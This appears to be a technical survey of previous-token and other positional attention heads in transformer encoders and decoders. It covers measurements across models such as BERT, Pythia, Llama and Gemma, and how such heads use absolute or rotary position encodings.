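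The fixed patterns had some drawbacks that don't show in the overall scores. Learned attention helped with long sentences. With one decoder layer, the model with seven fixed heads was also slightly worse than the fully learned model at choosing the right translation for ambiguous German words (79.3% correct against 80.4% on one test). Switching off its one learned head lowered its accuracy to 76.1%. With six decoder layers, the model with seven fixed heads did as well as the fully learned one or slightly better, but switching off the learned head still lowered its accuracy. That head may have specialised in meaning because the other seven could not. The tests of ambiguous words did not include a model trained with all eight heads fixed, which might have learned another way to choose the right translation.

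The experiment shows that a translation encoder can work well without learning where its heads should attend. Because the researchers built these patterns into the encoder, the result can't tell us whether encoders always learn them in ordinary training. Answering that requires inspecting ordinary trained models, as Clark and colleagues and Voita and colleagues did. The decoder kept all of its learned attention, both to its own output and to the encoder, and a deeper decoder seems to have made up for some of what the encoder lacked.

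### What a positional head carries

A head that always attends to the next word still produces a different output for each word it attends to. *exBERT* illustrates this with a next-word head in BERT's third layer. In the phrase "the din of her city", the tool took the head's output at "of", where the head was attending to "her". It then searched an annotated copy of a Wizard of Oz book for the 50 positions where the head's output was most similar.

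These are the 50 cases mentioned earlier, and they were far from a random selection of places in the book. The current word tended to be a preposition, like "of", and the next word a possessive, like "her", so the output must carry information about the current word.

It's less clear why the matches also share the type of the current word, which this head doesn't attend to. The vector at "her" may already have contained information about "of" by the third layer, since Clark and colleagues found a previous-token head in layer 2. The pattern may also arise because possessives often follow prepositions. A single search can't distinguish between these explanations.

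### Newer encoders

Research from 2026 adds evidence from other kinds of bidirectional model, mostly about heads that matter for one task. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied masked diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. Their models are small and attention-only, with two or three layers of 16 heads each. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so the model could fill in a masked token by finding its counterpart in the other copy.

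All six models analysed had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in the first layer. Each model's score was how much the repetition raised the log probability of the correct token, in nats (units of natural logarithm). The two-layer models scored 3.5 to 3.9. Replacing the previous-token head's output with its average lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5, and doing the same to the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. Weaker heads attended two places away in either direction, and ablating one of them lowered the score by only 0.4 to 0.7.

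Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which a masked token's left neighbour pointed to one answer and its right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, while removing the next-token head shifted it towards the left neighbour's. These heads appeared in all six models, but the task rewards attention to neighbours, and larger models may divide the work among more heads.

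Protein models provide evidence at a larger scale. They are encoders whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two such models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a masked amino acid when the surrounding segment occurs twice in the protein. They identified the heads that mattered consistently for this task, then sorted them into three groups by their behaviour.

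Heads that attend at fixed offsets were the largest group in both models, with 99 of the 149 important heads in ESM-3 and 62 of 102 in ESM-C. They appeared from early to late layers, and some attended backwards and others forwards. Their attention changed little when the researchers replaced the other copy of the segment with similar amino acids, as expected of positional heads. They had little direct effect on the prediction and worked mainly through later components.

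These counts include heads with an offset of any number of places, not just previous-token heads. The offset also varied somewhat: Pomerants and colleagues found that in the ESM-3 group, the standard deviation of the distance to each head's most-attended token averaged 0.8% of the protein's length. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that is between two and three places, although a head with a fixed offset and a few long jumps would produce the same figure. The 99 heads are about 9% of the 1,152 in ESM-3, but the researchers sorted only the heads that mattered for repeats, so the share in the whole model could be higher.

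ESM2-8M, a six-layer protein encoder with rotary position encoding, may also have previous-token heads. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced how it predicts that a protein starts with methionine, as most do. Several of its heads use rotary position information to attend to a start-of-sequence token when the masked amino acid comes first. The start token is then the previous token, so these could be previous-token heads, but they could also be heads that find the start token only at close range.

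There is less evidence for modern text encoders. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes ModernBERT as combining rotary encoding with layers that alternate between local and global attention, and as handling texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The base model has 22 layers of 12 heads. There appears to be no published count of ModernBERT's positional heads, and the 2026 studies of diffusion and protein models don't cover multilingual encoders.

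BERT's figures may not apply to ModernBERT, which has both global and local attention layers. To put 90% of its attention on the previous token, a head needs a score margin of 11.2 over the other tokens in a global layer, where it can attend to all 8,192 tokens, but only 7.0 in a local layer, where it can attend to 128. Previous-token heads might therefore be more common in the local layers.

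## How regularly do they appear in decoder models?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described it as widely accepted that previous-token heads form in many transformer language models. Later measurements on decoders with 14 million to 8 billion parameters support this. Models differ much more in how many of these heads they have and in which layers than in whether they have them. The layers can differ even between copies of a model trained from different random weights.

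### Models with up to 1 billion active parameters

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports previous-token heads in six decoders, including OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each OLMoE layer has 64 alternative feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each token separately), called experts, and sends each token through only 8 of them. As a result, only about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active for any one token. The table gives each head's selectivity, the ratio of its attention on the previous token to its attention elsewhere.

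| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Previous-token heads | Sharpest heads (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124M | 12 × 12 | 9 | L6H9 (27,776) |
| Pythia 160M | 12 × 12 | 9 | L3H2 (81,792) |
| Pythia 410M | 24 × 16 | 25 | L5H2 (23,634) |
| Pythia 1B | 16 × 8 | 8 | L3H5 (9.8 × 10⁷), L6H3 (1.1 × 10⁶), L3H6 (770), L1H3 (374) |
| OLMo 1B | 16 × 16 | 9 | L11H10 (10,477), L0H5 (654), L1H2 (486), L0H6 (239) |
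| OLMoE | 16 × 16 | 8 | L8H10 (5,178), L0H1 (2,369), L6H6 (2,088), L8H13 (605) |

The paper found 25 of these heads in Pythia 410M and 8 in Pythia 1B, but this does not show that larger models have fewer, because it counted them differently. For the three smaller models, it classified only a shortlist of heads whose outputs varied in many directions across inputs, and used a selectivity threshold of 30. For the 1B-class models, it checked every head and used a threshold of 100. Pythia 1B also has only a third as many heads in total as Pythia 410M.

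The 1B-class models have similar numbers of previous-token heads, with 8 or 9 at a threshold of 100 and 11 to 13 at a threshold of 50, but their share of all heads ranges from 3% in OLMoE to 6% in Pythia 1B. Attention sinks may explain part of this gap, because a head counts only if the previous token is its most selective target. At least 70% of the heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE favour the first token, compared with 54% in Pythia 1B.

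The best comparison for OLMoE is OLMo 1B, a dense model with the same number of heads and similar training data. OLMo 1B has nine previous-token heads and OLMoE has eight. The similar counts are unsurprising, since experts replace the feed-forward blocks, not the attention heads.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also reports that each of the three smaller models has exactly one head with extreme selectivity, and suggests that this is a regularity of the architecture. The 1B-class models don't all fit this pattern. Pythia 1B has two heads with selectivity above a million, both far sharper than any in the smaller models. If the baseline is the average attention on all other tokens, OLMoE's three sharpest heads put about 95%, 90% and 89% of their attention on the previous token, so the top one is only slightly sharper than the others. OLMo 1B fits the pattern, with one head at about 98% and the next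 at 72%.

The paper describes these heads as concentrated in layers 0 to 3. Seven of the twelve heads it names in the 1B-class models are in those layers, but the sharpest heads are in layer 11 of OLMo 1B and layer 8 of OLMoE, both of which have 16 layers.

### Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

Cheng and colleagues examined Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which all use rotary position encoding. They listed the heads with an average weight of at least 0.1 at a given offset. Some heads qualify at more than one offset. The lists add up to the following totals.

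| Offset | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| 1 (previous token) | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At offset 1, 9% of the heads in Gemma qualify, 5% in Llama and 11% in Qwen. Much of Qwen's lead comes from heads that share keys. To save memory, Qwen2.5-7B has groups of seven heads that use the same keys and values, and Llama3-8B has groups of four. Every head in Gemma-7B has its own. In layer 24 of Qwen, five of the six qualifying heads belong to one group. If heads that share keys are counted once, the totals are 41 in Qwen, 35 in Llama and 39 in Gemma. The heads in a group still have separate queries, so they can attend to different tokens, but when they all attend to the previous token, they read the same value vector.

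A threshold of 0.1 also includes many heads that attend mostly to other positions. The next table shows the three strongest heads at offset 1 in each model, with their average attention to the previous token on long documents and on random tokens.

| Model | Head | Documents | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-7B | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-7B | L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
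| Llama3-8B | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 |
| Llama3-8B | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Llama3-8B | L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 |

On documents, only one of Gemma's 39 heads and two of Llama's 50 give most of their attention to the previous token. Qwen has at least three such heads. Gemma resembles GPT-2 small, where one head is far ahead of the rest, but Llama and Qwen have two or three heads of similar strength. This is further evidence against a rule that each model has one extreme head.

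The qualifying heads are more common in early layers, but every quarter of each model's layers contains some. The first quarter has 22 of the 39 in Gemma, 17 of the 50 in Llama and 43 of the 86 in Qwen. Qwen also has 23 in its last quarter. Several of the strongest heads are in the middle of the network or later.

The heads that qualify at offset 2 mostly attend broadly to recent tokens, since 43 of the 56 also qualify at offset 1. Llama's L0H0 qualifies at every offset from 1 to 4. A few heads are exceptions, including Llama's L1H21, which gives 0.165 of its attention to the token two places back (0.410 on random tokens) and doesn't qualify at offset 1. Another is Qwen's L1H0, which qualifies only at offsets 3 and 4. Elhage and colleagues saw no heads at offset 2 in their much smaller models. Such heads exist in some larger models, although they are rare and fairly weak.

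Another way to measure how much a model uses the previous token is to add up attention across all heads. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) does this by relative position, leaving out sinks. Within a window of about 2,000 tokens, the previous token receives 8.1% of the remaining attention, and everything from the current token to 64 places back receives about half. These totals need no threshold for what counts as a previous-token head, but they can't show how the attention is distributed across heads. The 8.1% could come from a few heads that attend to nothing else or from a small contribution by every head.

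### What the random-token test shows

All nine heads in the table give the previous token more than half of their attention on random tokens, so the pattern does not depend on meaningful text. But eight of the nine attend to it less on real documents, whereas a head whose attention depended only on position would score the same on both. L1H20 in Llama gives tokens other than the previous one 67% of its attention on documents and 25% on random tokens, so something in ordinary text must shift its attention to them.

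Punctuation and line breaks are one possible cause. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed, the main previous-token head also attends to boundaries in the text, and tokens sampled uniformly from a large vocabulary would rarely include such boundaries. If the same is true of these larger models, tests on random tokens overestimate how much the heads attend to the previous token in normal use.

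Cheng and colleagues conclude from the test that the behaviour is "intrinsic to the model architecture", which goes further than the evidence. The test changes the prompts but uses the same trained weights, so it shows that those weights produce the pattern on almost any text. It can't separate the architecture's contribution from that of training, which would require testing the same architecture before training. Their mathematical proof also depends on training. It shows that a small transformer with rotary encoding develops these heads through gradient descent, given certain conditions on the token embeddings and the rotation frequencies.

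They also looked for the much fainter lines at offsets from 500 to 5,000. The threshold was 0.001, five times the attention each token would get if a head spread it evenly over 5,000 tokens. They skipped offsets from 5 to 499 because related words often occur at such distances, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of position. Gemma had no heads above the 0.001 threshold.

The long-range heads listed for Llama are all in the first two layers. One, L0H29, qualifies at 46 separate offsets between 563 and 3,574, so it doesn't specialise in one distance the way a previous-token head does. Two others, L1H16 and L1H18, have a faint line at offset 3,827 but also qualify at offset 1. Llama's strongest previous-token head has a score 560 times as high as 0.001.

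### Retraining the same model

Even if every training run produces a previous-token head, it may not be the same head each time. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, because swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. But a head's layer matters, because the head can only use information from earlier layers and pass its output to later ones.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares nine training runs at each of four Pythia model sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Runs of the same size used the same data and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. At 16 points in training, Trott measured each head's average attention to the previous token on sentences from ten English stories.

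Trott tracked the highest score of any head in each training run. It followed almost the same course every time, with an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Strong attention to the previous token appeared only after about 1,000 training steps, which is direct evidence that the architecture alone does not produce it.

The layer where these heads formed was much less consistent than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across all four sizes, attention to the previous token was lower on average in later layers, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The layer findings are also less secure, because they changed when Trott instead compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, while the timing results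 held.

The larger models reached higher scores, which may partly be because they have more heads. The highest of 384 scores in the largest model will tend to exceed the highest of 24 in the smallest, even if typical heads score no higher. Trott also measured only attention, so the experiment can't show whether the heads had the same effect on predictions in every run.

A smaller experiment showed the same mix of regularity and variation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports four training runs of a two-layer model, each with one or two previous-token heads. In three of the runs, these were head 1, head 4, and heads 0 and 3 respectively, all in the first layer. That shared layer is to be expected, because all the runs also developed induction heads, which rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and in a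 two-layer model that can only be the first.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a much larger comparison but did not separate heads by type. They trained 1,210 models across 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, repeating most designs 50 times. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least consistent, while the last layers were more consistent again.

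These results suggest that a previous-token head in an early layer is likely to have a close counterpart in another run, and that one in a middle layer may not. However, the similarity measure gives fairly high values even to very different heads when texts are short. Comparing a perfect previous-token head with one that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives

similarity = √(Hₙ / n),  where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

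Bali and colleagues found that the similarity between heads fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words. Some of that fall may come from the measure itself. The cosine similarity between a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens and one that attends to a single token at each position is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Two heads that both put most of their attention on the same sink would also look nearly identical, whatever they do with the rest.

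*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also includes an experiment with six seeds, but it concerns heads that retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. The heads that the method picked out were all in the first of eight layers in one run and in the last three layers in the other five runs. The heads important for a task can therefore be in very different layers from one run to another. This is only weak evidence about previous-token heads, because they find their target by distance and not by content. The paper's previous-token counts cover six models, each trained once, so the differences between them in layer and sharpness could come from the seed as well as from the design or the training data.

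### Beyond 8 billion parameters

It's uncertain whether the counts hold for much larger models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) covers 67 open models with 270 million to 117 billion parameters, including mixture-of-experts models. Its main measure is the average attention a token receives from a head, taken over all the tokens that can attend to it and weighted by how much the head copies from that token.

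This average removes the distance information that would identify a previous-token head. Leaving the weighting aside, a head that always attends to the previous token would look almost identical to one that always attends to the current token, because both give nearly every token in the text the same total attention.

To measure how consistently models divide attention among their heads, Maiorca and colleagues calculated each head's share of the model's total weighted attention, then averaged the shares within ten bands of relative depth. Results from two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99 within a single model, but the correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37. Positional heads that work the same way on any text could explain the stability within a model, but so could other types of head. The low agreement between models is a reason not to assume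 that previous-token heads in a model with 100 billion parameters are at the same relative depth as in Llama3-8B, or account for the same share of weighted attention.

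## How does a head find the previous token from absolute position embeddings?

A model with absolute position embeddings adds a vector pᵢ for position i to the embedding eᵢ of the token there. Leaving out normalisation, the first layer's logit between positions i and j then has four parts:

sᵢⱼ√d_k = eᵢW_QK eⱼᵀ + eᵢW_QK pⱼᵀ + pᵢW_QK eⱼᵀ + pᵢW_QK pⱼᵀ

Only the last part does not depend on the two tokens, so the obvious design for a previous-token head is a QK circuit that maps pᵢ to something close to pᵢ₋₁, making the key at the previous position the best match. GPT-2 has 1,024 positions, and the circuit is much simpler if a single operation maps each position's embedding to the previous one.

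### One rotation for every position

Sinusoidal encodings allow exactly that. Each frequency ω contributes a pair of numbers, (cos ωi, sin ωi), which is a point on a circle that moves round by ω radians per token. The pair for the previous position is

cos ω(i − 1) = cos ω · cos ωi + sin ω · sin ωi
sin ω(i − 1) = −sin ω · cos ωi + cos ω · sin ωi

The coefficients form a 2×2 rotation matrix with rows (cos ω, sin ω) and (−sin ω, cos ω). The matrix doesn't depend on i, so the same weights work at every position. Replacing ω with kω in the matrix gives the position k tokens back. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this property as the reason for choosing sines and cosines, although learned embeddings performed almost identically in its tests.

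A set of exercises on Transformer Circuits, a site for interpretability research by Anthropic, asks readers to build a previous-token head this way. The query matrix rotates each pair back by one token and the key matrix leaves it alone. Each frequency then adds this to the logit, with λ for its strength:

λ cos ω(i − 1 − j)

The logit peaks at j = i − 1 and falls equally on both sides. At the original transformer's fastest frequency, ω = 1, the previous token's logit is 0.46λ higher than that of the current token or the token two back. But that wave repeats about every 6.3 tokens, so the token seven places back gets 0.96λ, almost as much as the previous token. Slower waves can separate those two, but they hardly distinguish neighbours. With a wavelength of 100 tokens, the previous token's logit is only 0.002λ higher than the current token's. A head therefore needs both fast and slow waves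 to pick out the previous token precisely.

### GPT-2's helix

GPT-2 learns its position vectors from scratch, but they still vary with position in a wave-like pattern. Yedidia found in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional position vectors. In those three dimensions, all positions except the first and last lie along a helix. Of nine GPT-2 models trained by OpenAI or Stanford, eight had a clear helix and GPT-2 XL had a weaker one.

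Each step along a helix is the same rotation plus the same small shift along the axis, so a head could use the rotation trick here too. Steps along a straight line would also be identical. One explanation for why the embeddings form a helix instead, from the discussion of Yedidia's post, is that normalisation rescales every vector to a similar length, which would make distant positions on a line almost indistinguishable. A helix keeps them apart without very long vectors.

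Not all models that learn absolute embeddings have the helix. In the OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model has a periodic pattern like GPT-2's, but the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones do not.

GPT-2's waves are also mostly slow. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolated the effect of position by averaging the residual stream at each position over thousands of texts. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies explained more than 99% of the resulting pattern, a greater concentration on low frequencies than in the original sinusoidal encoding. A GPT-2 head that simply targeted the previous position would therefore give the positions next to it nearly the same logit.

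### Blurring the positions

GPT-2 small's main previous-token heads don't seem to look up the previous position's vector. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten gives ten consecutive positions the same vector, so a head that relied on those vectors should be unable to tell those positions apart. Yet the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly change. The model also still tracks word order. After a series of examples of repeating a string, it puts more than 99% of its probability on the right first word for both "apple orange" and "orange apple". Performance starts to break down only when the groups contain about 50 to 100 positions.

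These heads could instead use position information that earlier layers have processed. One way to isolate this information is to run the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtract the average over all positions. At layer 2, the result is another helix. It lies in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the first helix (the angles between the two subspaces are 8 to 10 degrees) but traces a different path within it. The result is almost the same whichever token is repeated.

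Averaging this processed signal in groups of ten just before layer 2 severely disrupts L2H2, so the head needs precise positions. It can get them from the processed signal when the original vectors are too coarse.

Two later studies support the idea of a processed signal. Song and Zhong found a spiral in nearly every layer of GPT-2, and argue that it isn't just the original one carried forward by the residual stream. The spiral's vectors grow more than a hundredfold in length across the layers, and those before the first layer are nearly at right angles to those after it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested the idea while studying why heads attend to the first token. They swapped the position signals of the first two tokens in the output of the first layer's feed-forward block. Average attention to the first token stayed at 56%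 when they swapped the original vectors, but fell to 4% when they swapped the versions that the feed-forward block had transformed.

However, only attention could restore the detail lost in blurring. The feed-forward block can't explain the result because it processes each position separately and would treat identical position vectors identically. A head that spreads its attention over all earlier tokens averages over one more token at each successive position, so the causal mask alone makes its output vary with position.

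*Positional kernels of attention heads*, an informal study, estimates how each head in GPT-2 small would distribute its attention if only position mattered. Layer 1 has many heads with broad or uniform attention, while layers 2 and 3 have many that favour the few most recent tokens. This order is consistent with the later heads using what the earlier ones write, but it doesn't prove that they do.

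Heads in layer 0 read the embeddings directly, since no earlier layer has processed them. *Positional kernels of attention heads* finds that three of these heads, L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7, favour nearby tokens. Blurring the original position embeddings clearly affects L0H4 and L0H7, but has no clear effect on most other heads in the first two layers.

### A slope, a penalty and the mask

L2H2 combines three effects, which are visible in its logits before the softmax.

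1. Among nearby positions, later ones get higher logits.
2. Tokens that match the current token get lower logits, which puts a dark line on the main diagonal.
3. The causal mask removes every token after the current one.

The first effect alone would direct attention to future tokens. The causal mask blocks those, so the current token would score highest, but the penalty for matching tokens lowers its score. The previous token, which is the next latest, then scores highest.

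The query points along the helix toward later positions, instead of at one particular position. A circle shows why this is more robust. A query of (−sin ωi, cos ωi), at right angles to the current position's vector, gives the token d places back a logit of −λ sin ωd. With a wavelength of 100 tokens, the logit drops by 0.063λ from the current token to the previous one. That drop is about 32 times the previous token's lead over its neighbours when the query points straight at the previous position. The larger gap matters because information about the tokens leaks into the directions that carry position, and a small lead would often be lost in that noise.

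In L2H2 and L3H3, the second-strongest diagonal of the attention pattern is about a third as strong as the previous-token diagonal. For a rough estimate of how the effects combine, suppose that each step back cuts a token's weight to a third, which lowers its logit by ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose also that matching the current token lowers the logit by 5, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Effects included | Current token | Previous token | Two back | Further back |
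|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope and mask | 67% | 22% | 7% | 4% |
| Slope, mask and penalty | 1% | 66% | 22% | 11% |
| The same, but the previous token is identical to the current one | 4% | 1% | 63% | 32% |

With all three effects, the previous token gets about twice as much attention as everything else combined, as it does in L3H3. The last row shows that the design has a weakness with repeated tokens. The penalty depends on what the token is, so in a phrase like "had had" it applies to both copies, and the head skips to the token before them. Two identical tokens in a row also disturb previous-token attention in GPT-2 small, even in L4H11, which is otherwise very precise.

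The slope also can't continue all the way round a circle, because beyond half a turn −λ sin ωd becomes positive and tokens there would get higher logits than the current one. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) shows how layer 0 of GPT-2 avoids this. The paper uses the weights alone to split the layer's logits into separate terms. One term is the product of the position part of a key and the query bias, a learned constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, so it depends only on where the attended token is.

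In L0H7, this term rises almost steadily with position, while the position–position term goes up and down. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the nearest tokens, and the ups and downs nearly vanish. This predicted pattern roughly matched L0H7's average attention on real text, measured from position 500.

The prediction failed for L0H1. Its position terms also favour nearby tokens, but on real text it attends mostly to the current token because its preference for identical tokens outweighs those terms. L2H2 instead avoids identical tokens. Kamoda and colleagues' results support the slope, but they cover only layer 0 and don't test L2H2's penalty. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also lack the bias term, because they have no biases in these layers.

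Song and Zhong provide broader but less specific evidence. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position part of the logit is highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. They attribute this to smoothness, since positions near a peak on a smooth curve also score highly. However, the mask hides every token after the current one, so this result doesn't show whether the logit peaks at the current token or would have kept rising after it.

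### How L4H11 gets a sharper result

L4H11 is far more precise than L2H2, and its logits have a bright line at the previous token rather than a dark line at the current one.

Averaging the processed position signal in groups of ten just before L4H11 does little damage to the head's attention pattern, but the same change ruins L2H2's, so L4H11 must have another way to identify the previous token. A second intervention leaves the position vectors intact but prevents every fifth token from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts L4H11's pattern, so the head depends on information that attention in earlier layers has moved between tokens.

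The proposed explanation is that L4H11 combines the output of at least six less precise heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. All six have the dark diagonal. In "Mr Dursley slept", they would copy information about "urs" into the residual stream at "ley". L4H11 could then use that information in its query to find the token it came from. But if it matched only the token's identity, it would also attend to any earlier "urs" in the text. Information from several heads, or approximate position information, might help it identify the right one, but the experiments don't establish how this works.

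Blocking attention in layers 0 to 3 also doesn't isolate the six heads, because it affects every head in those layers, including those that attend broadly and help create the processed position signal. Removing only the six would better test whether L4H11 depends on them. The evidence that L4H11's own output matters is stronger, because redirecting its attention and doubling its output can change which word the model copies.

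The interventions on L2H2 and L4H11 come from one informal analysis of one small model, and its evidence is mostly attention patterns on individual prompts. Later work has confirmed the processed position signal and, in layer 0, the slope. No published work appears to have replicated the complete account, in GPT-2 small or in a larger model with absolute embeddings.

### A model that does use a peak

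A two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks comes closer to the obvious design. Its learned position vectors also form a helix, according to *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, another informal post, examines two of the model's first-layer heads by running the model on random tokens with only position vectors, with only token embeddings, and with both.

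The previous-token head is L0H3. From position 8, the position vectors alone give position 7 the highest logit, and positions 6 and 8 roughly tie for second. The rotation produces this symmetrical peak. L2H2's mechanism would instead give the current token a much lower logit than the token two places back.

Token embeddings alone give every position about the same logit, except for the special token that starts each text, which gets nearly all the attention. With both token and position embeddings, attention is mainly divided between the start token and the previous token, while the current token and the token two positions back get about 7% each. The position-only run probably makes the head look sharper than it is, because removing the token embeddings makes the position vectors relatively larger if the model normalises its input in the usual way.

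The look-back-two head has a broader peak. With position vectors alone, it gives 59% of its attention to the token two back, 28% to the previous token and about 10% to the token three back. The rotation doesn't have to be a whole number of tokens. If the logits near the peak follow a parabola, these weights put it about 1.8 tokens back. Adding the token embeddings spreads the attention over roughly the last five tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* accordingly describes an "averaging" head in a model of this kind, which stores a blend of the last four or five tokens. The look-back-two head prefers offset 2 much less strongly than L0H3 prefers offset 1, so it only partly contradicts Elhage and colleagues, who saw no heads at offset 2.

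L0H3 also can't attend from position 1 to position 0 using position vectors alone, probably because the model trained with the start token at position 0 and never had to treat that position as an ordinary one. Copying also fails when a token's first appearance is at position 0. When a token appears a second time, the model gives the token that followed it the first time an average probability of 0.055, but this falls to 0.0000072 if the first appearance was at position 0. The post does not establish that L0H3's attention causes this failure.

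Encoders need a peak like L0H3's because they have no mask to cut off attention scores that rise towards later tokens. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) found waves that could produce such a peak in the learned position vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. It also found that RoBERTa's attention concentrates on nearby tokens at specific offsets. BERT's previous-token and next-token heads could therefore use the same kind of rotation in opposite directions, but the waves alone don't show that they do.

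## How does a head find the previous token with rotary encodings?

GPT-2's heads have to recover positions from a residual stream that also carries information about the tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) makes this unnecessary because it adds nothing to the residual stream and acts directly on each head's queries and keys in every layer. Even if a head's queries and keys didn't depend on the tokens before RoPE was applied, its attention logits would vary with the offset between positions.

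### The logit as a sum of cosines

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i, it turns the m-th arrow by ωₘi radians, where ωₘ is the frequency of that pair. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If the query's arrow starts at an angle φₘ ahead of the key's, the rotations change that angle to φₘ + ωₘ(i − j). Writing δ for the offset i − j and adding up the pairs gives

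sᵢⱼ = Σₘ λₘ cos(ωₘδ + φₘ)

where λₘ, the strength of the frequency, is the product of the two lengths divided by √d_k. The positions i and j now matter only through the offset.

Every cosine peaks at offset 1 if φₘ = −ωₘ, which means that each query arrow starts one step behind the key arrow. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, describe a head that works this way. All its keys are the same vector, whatever the token, and all its queries are that vector turned back by one step. RoPE turns the query at position i one step further than the key at position i − 1, so those two line up exactly, and the logit becomes

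sᵢⱼ = Σₘ λₘ cos(ωₘ(δ − 1))

Their proof turns the keys forward instead of the queries back, which is equivalent because only the angle between them matters. Turning the queries back by r steps would put the peak at offset r, so RoPE does not inherently favour the previous token. It does not always favour nearby tokens either, although its inventors justified it partly on the grounds that it does. Barbero and colleagues show that the logits tend to fall with distance when queries and keys start out pointing the same way, but not when they are random.

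### Why one frequency is not enough

This is the same curve that sinusoidal encodings can produce, and it has the same weakness. The fastest wave advances 1 radian per token, so it nearly repeats after 44 tokens. It never repeats exactly at a whole number of tokens, because π is irrational, but seven turns take 43.98 tokens, so the token at offset 45 scores cos(44), or 0.9998 of the peak.

Adding a wave of 0.1 radians per token fixes this particular problem. At offset 45 that wave contributes cos(4.4), or −0.31, which cuts the total to about 0.35 of its peak. The next table shows the logit as a share of its peak when all the waves have equal strength. The last column includes a third wave of 0.316 radians per token, halfway between the other two on a logarithmic scale.

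| Offset | 1 only | 1 and 0.1 | 1, 0.316 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

With two waves, offset 64 still nearly ties with the previous token, because both waves have almost completed a whole number of turns there. The third wave breaks that tie too. But the slower waves add little to the previous token's lead over its neighbours. If each wave has strength λ, the fastest contributes 0.46λ to that lead, and the other two contribute only 0.05λ and 0.005λ.

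A precise head therefore needs several fast waves with different frequencies. Gemma 7B has 128 frequencies per head, each about 7% slower than the one before, and ten of them are faster than half a radian per token. If those ten have equal strengths, the previous token scores 2.7λ higher than its neighbours, and the score at offset 45 falls to 6% of the peak.

Barbero and colleagues' proof needs only one frequency because it allows vectors of any length. For any maximum text length, long enough vectors bring the weight on the previous token as close to 1 as desired. But a head with only the fastest wave would need a strength of about 29,000 to reduce the weight on offset 45 to 1% of the previous token's weight. In one of Gemma's sharpest positional heads, no arrow is longer than about 10, which limits the strength of each frequency to 10 × 10 / 16, or about 6.

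### The frequencies that Gemma uses

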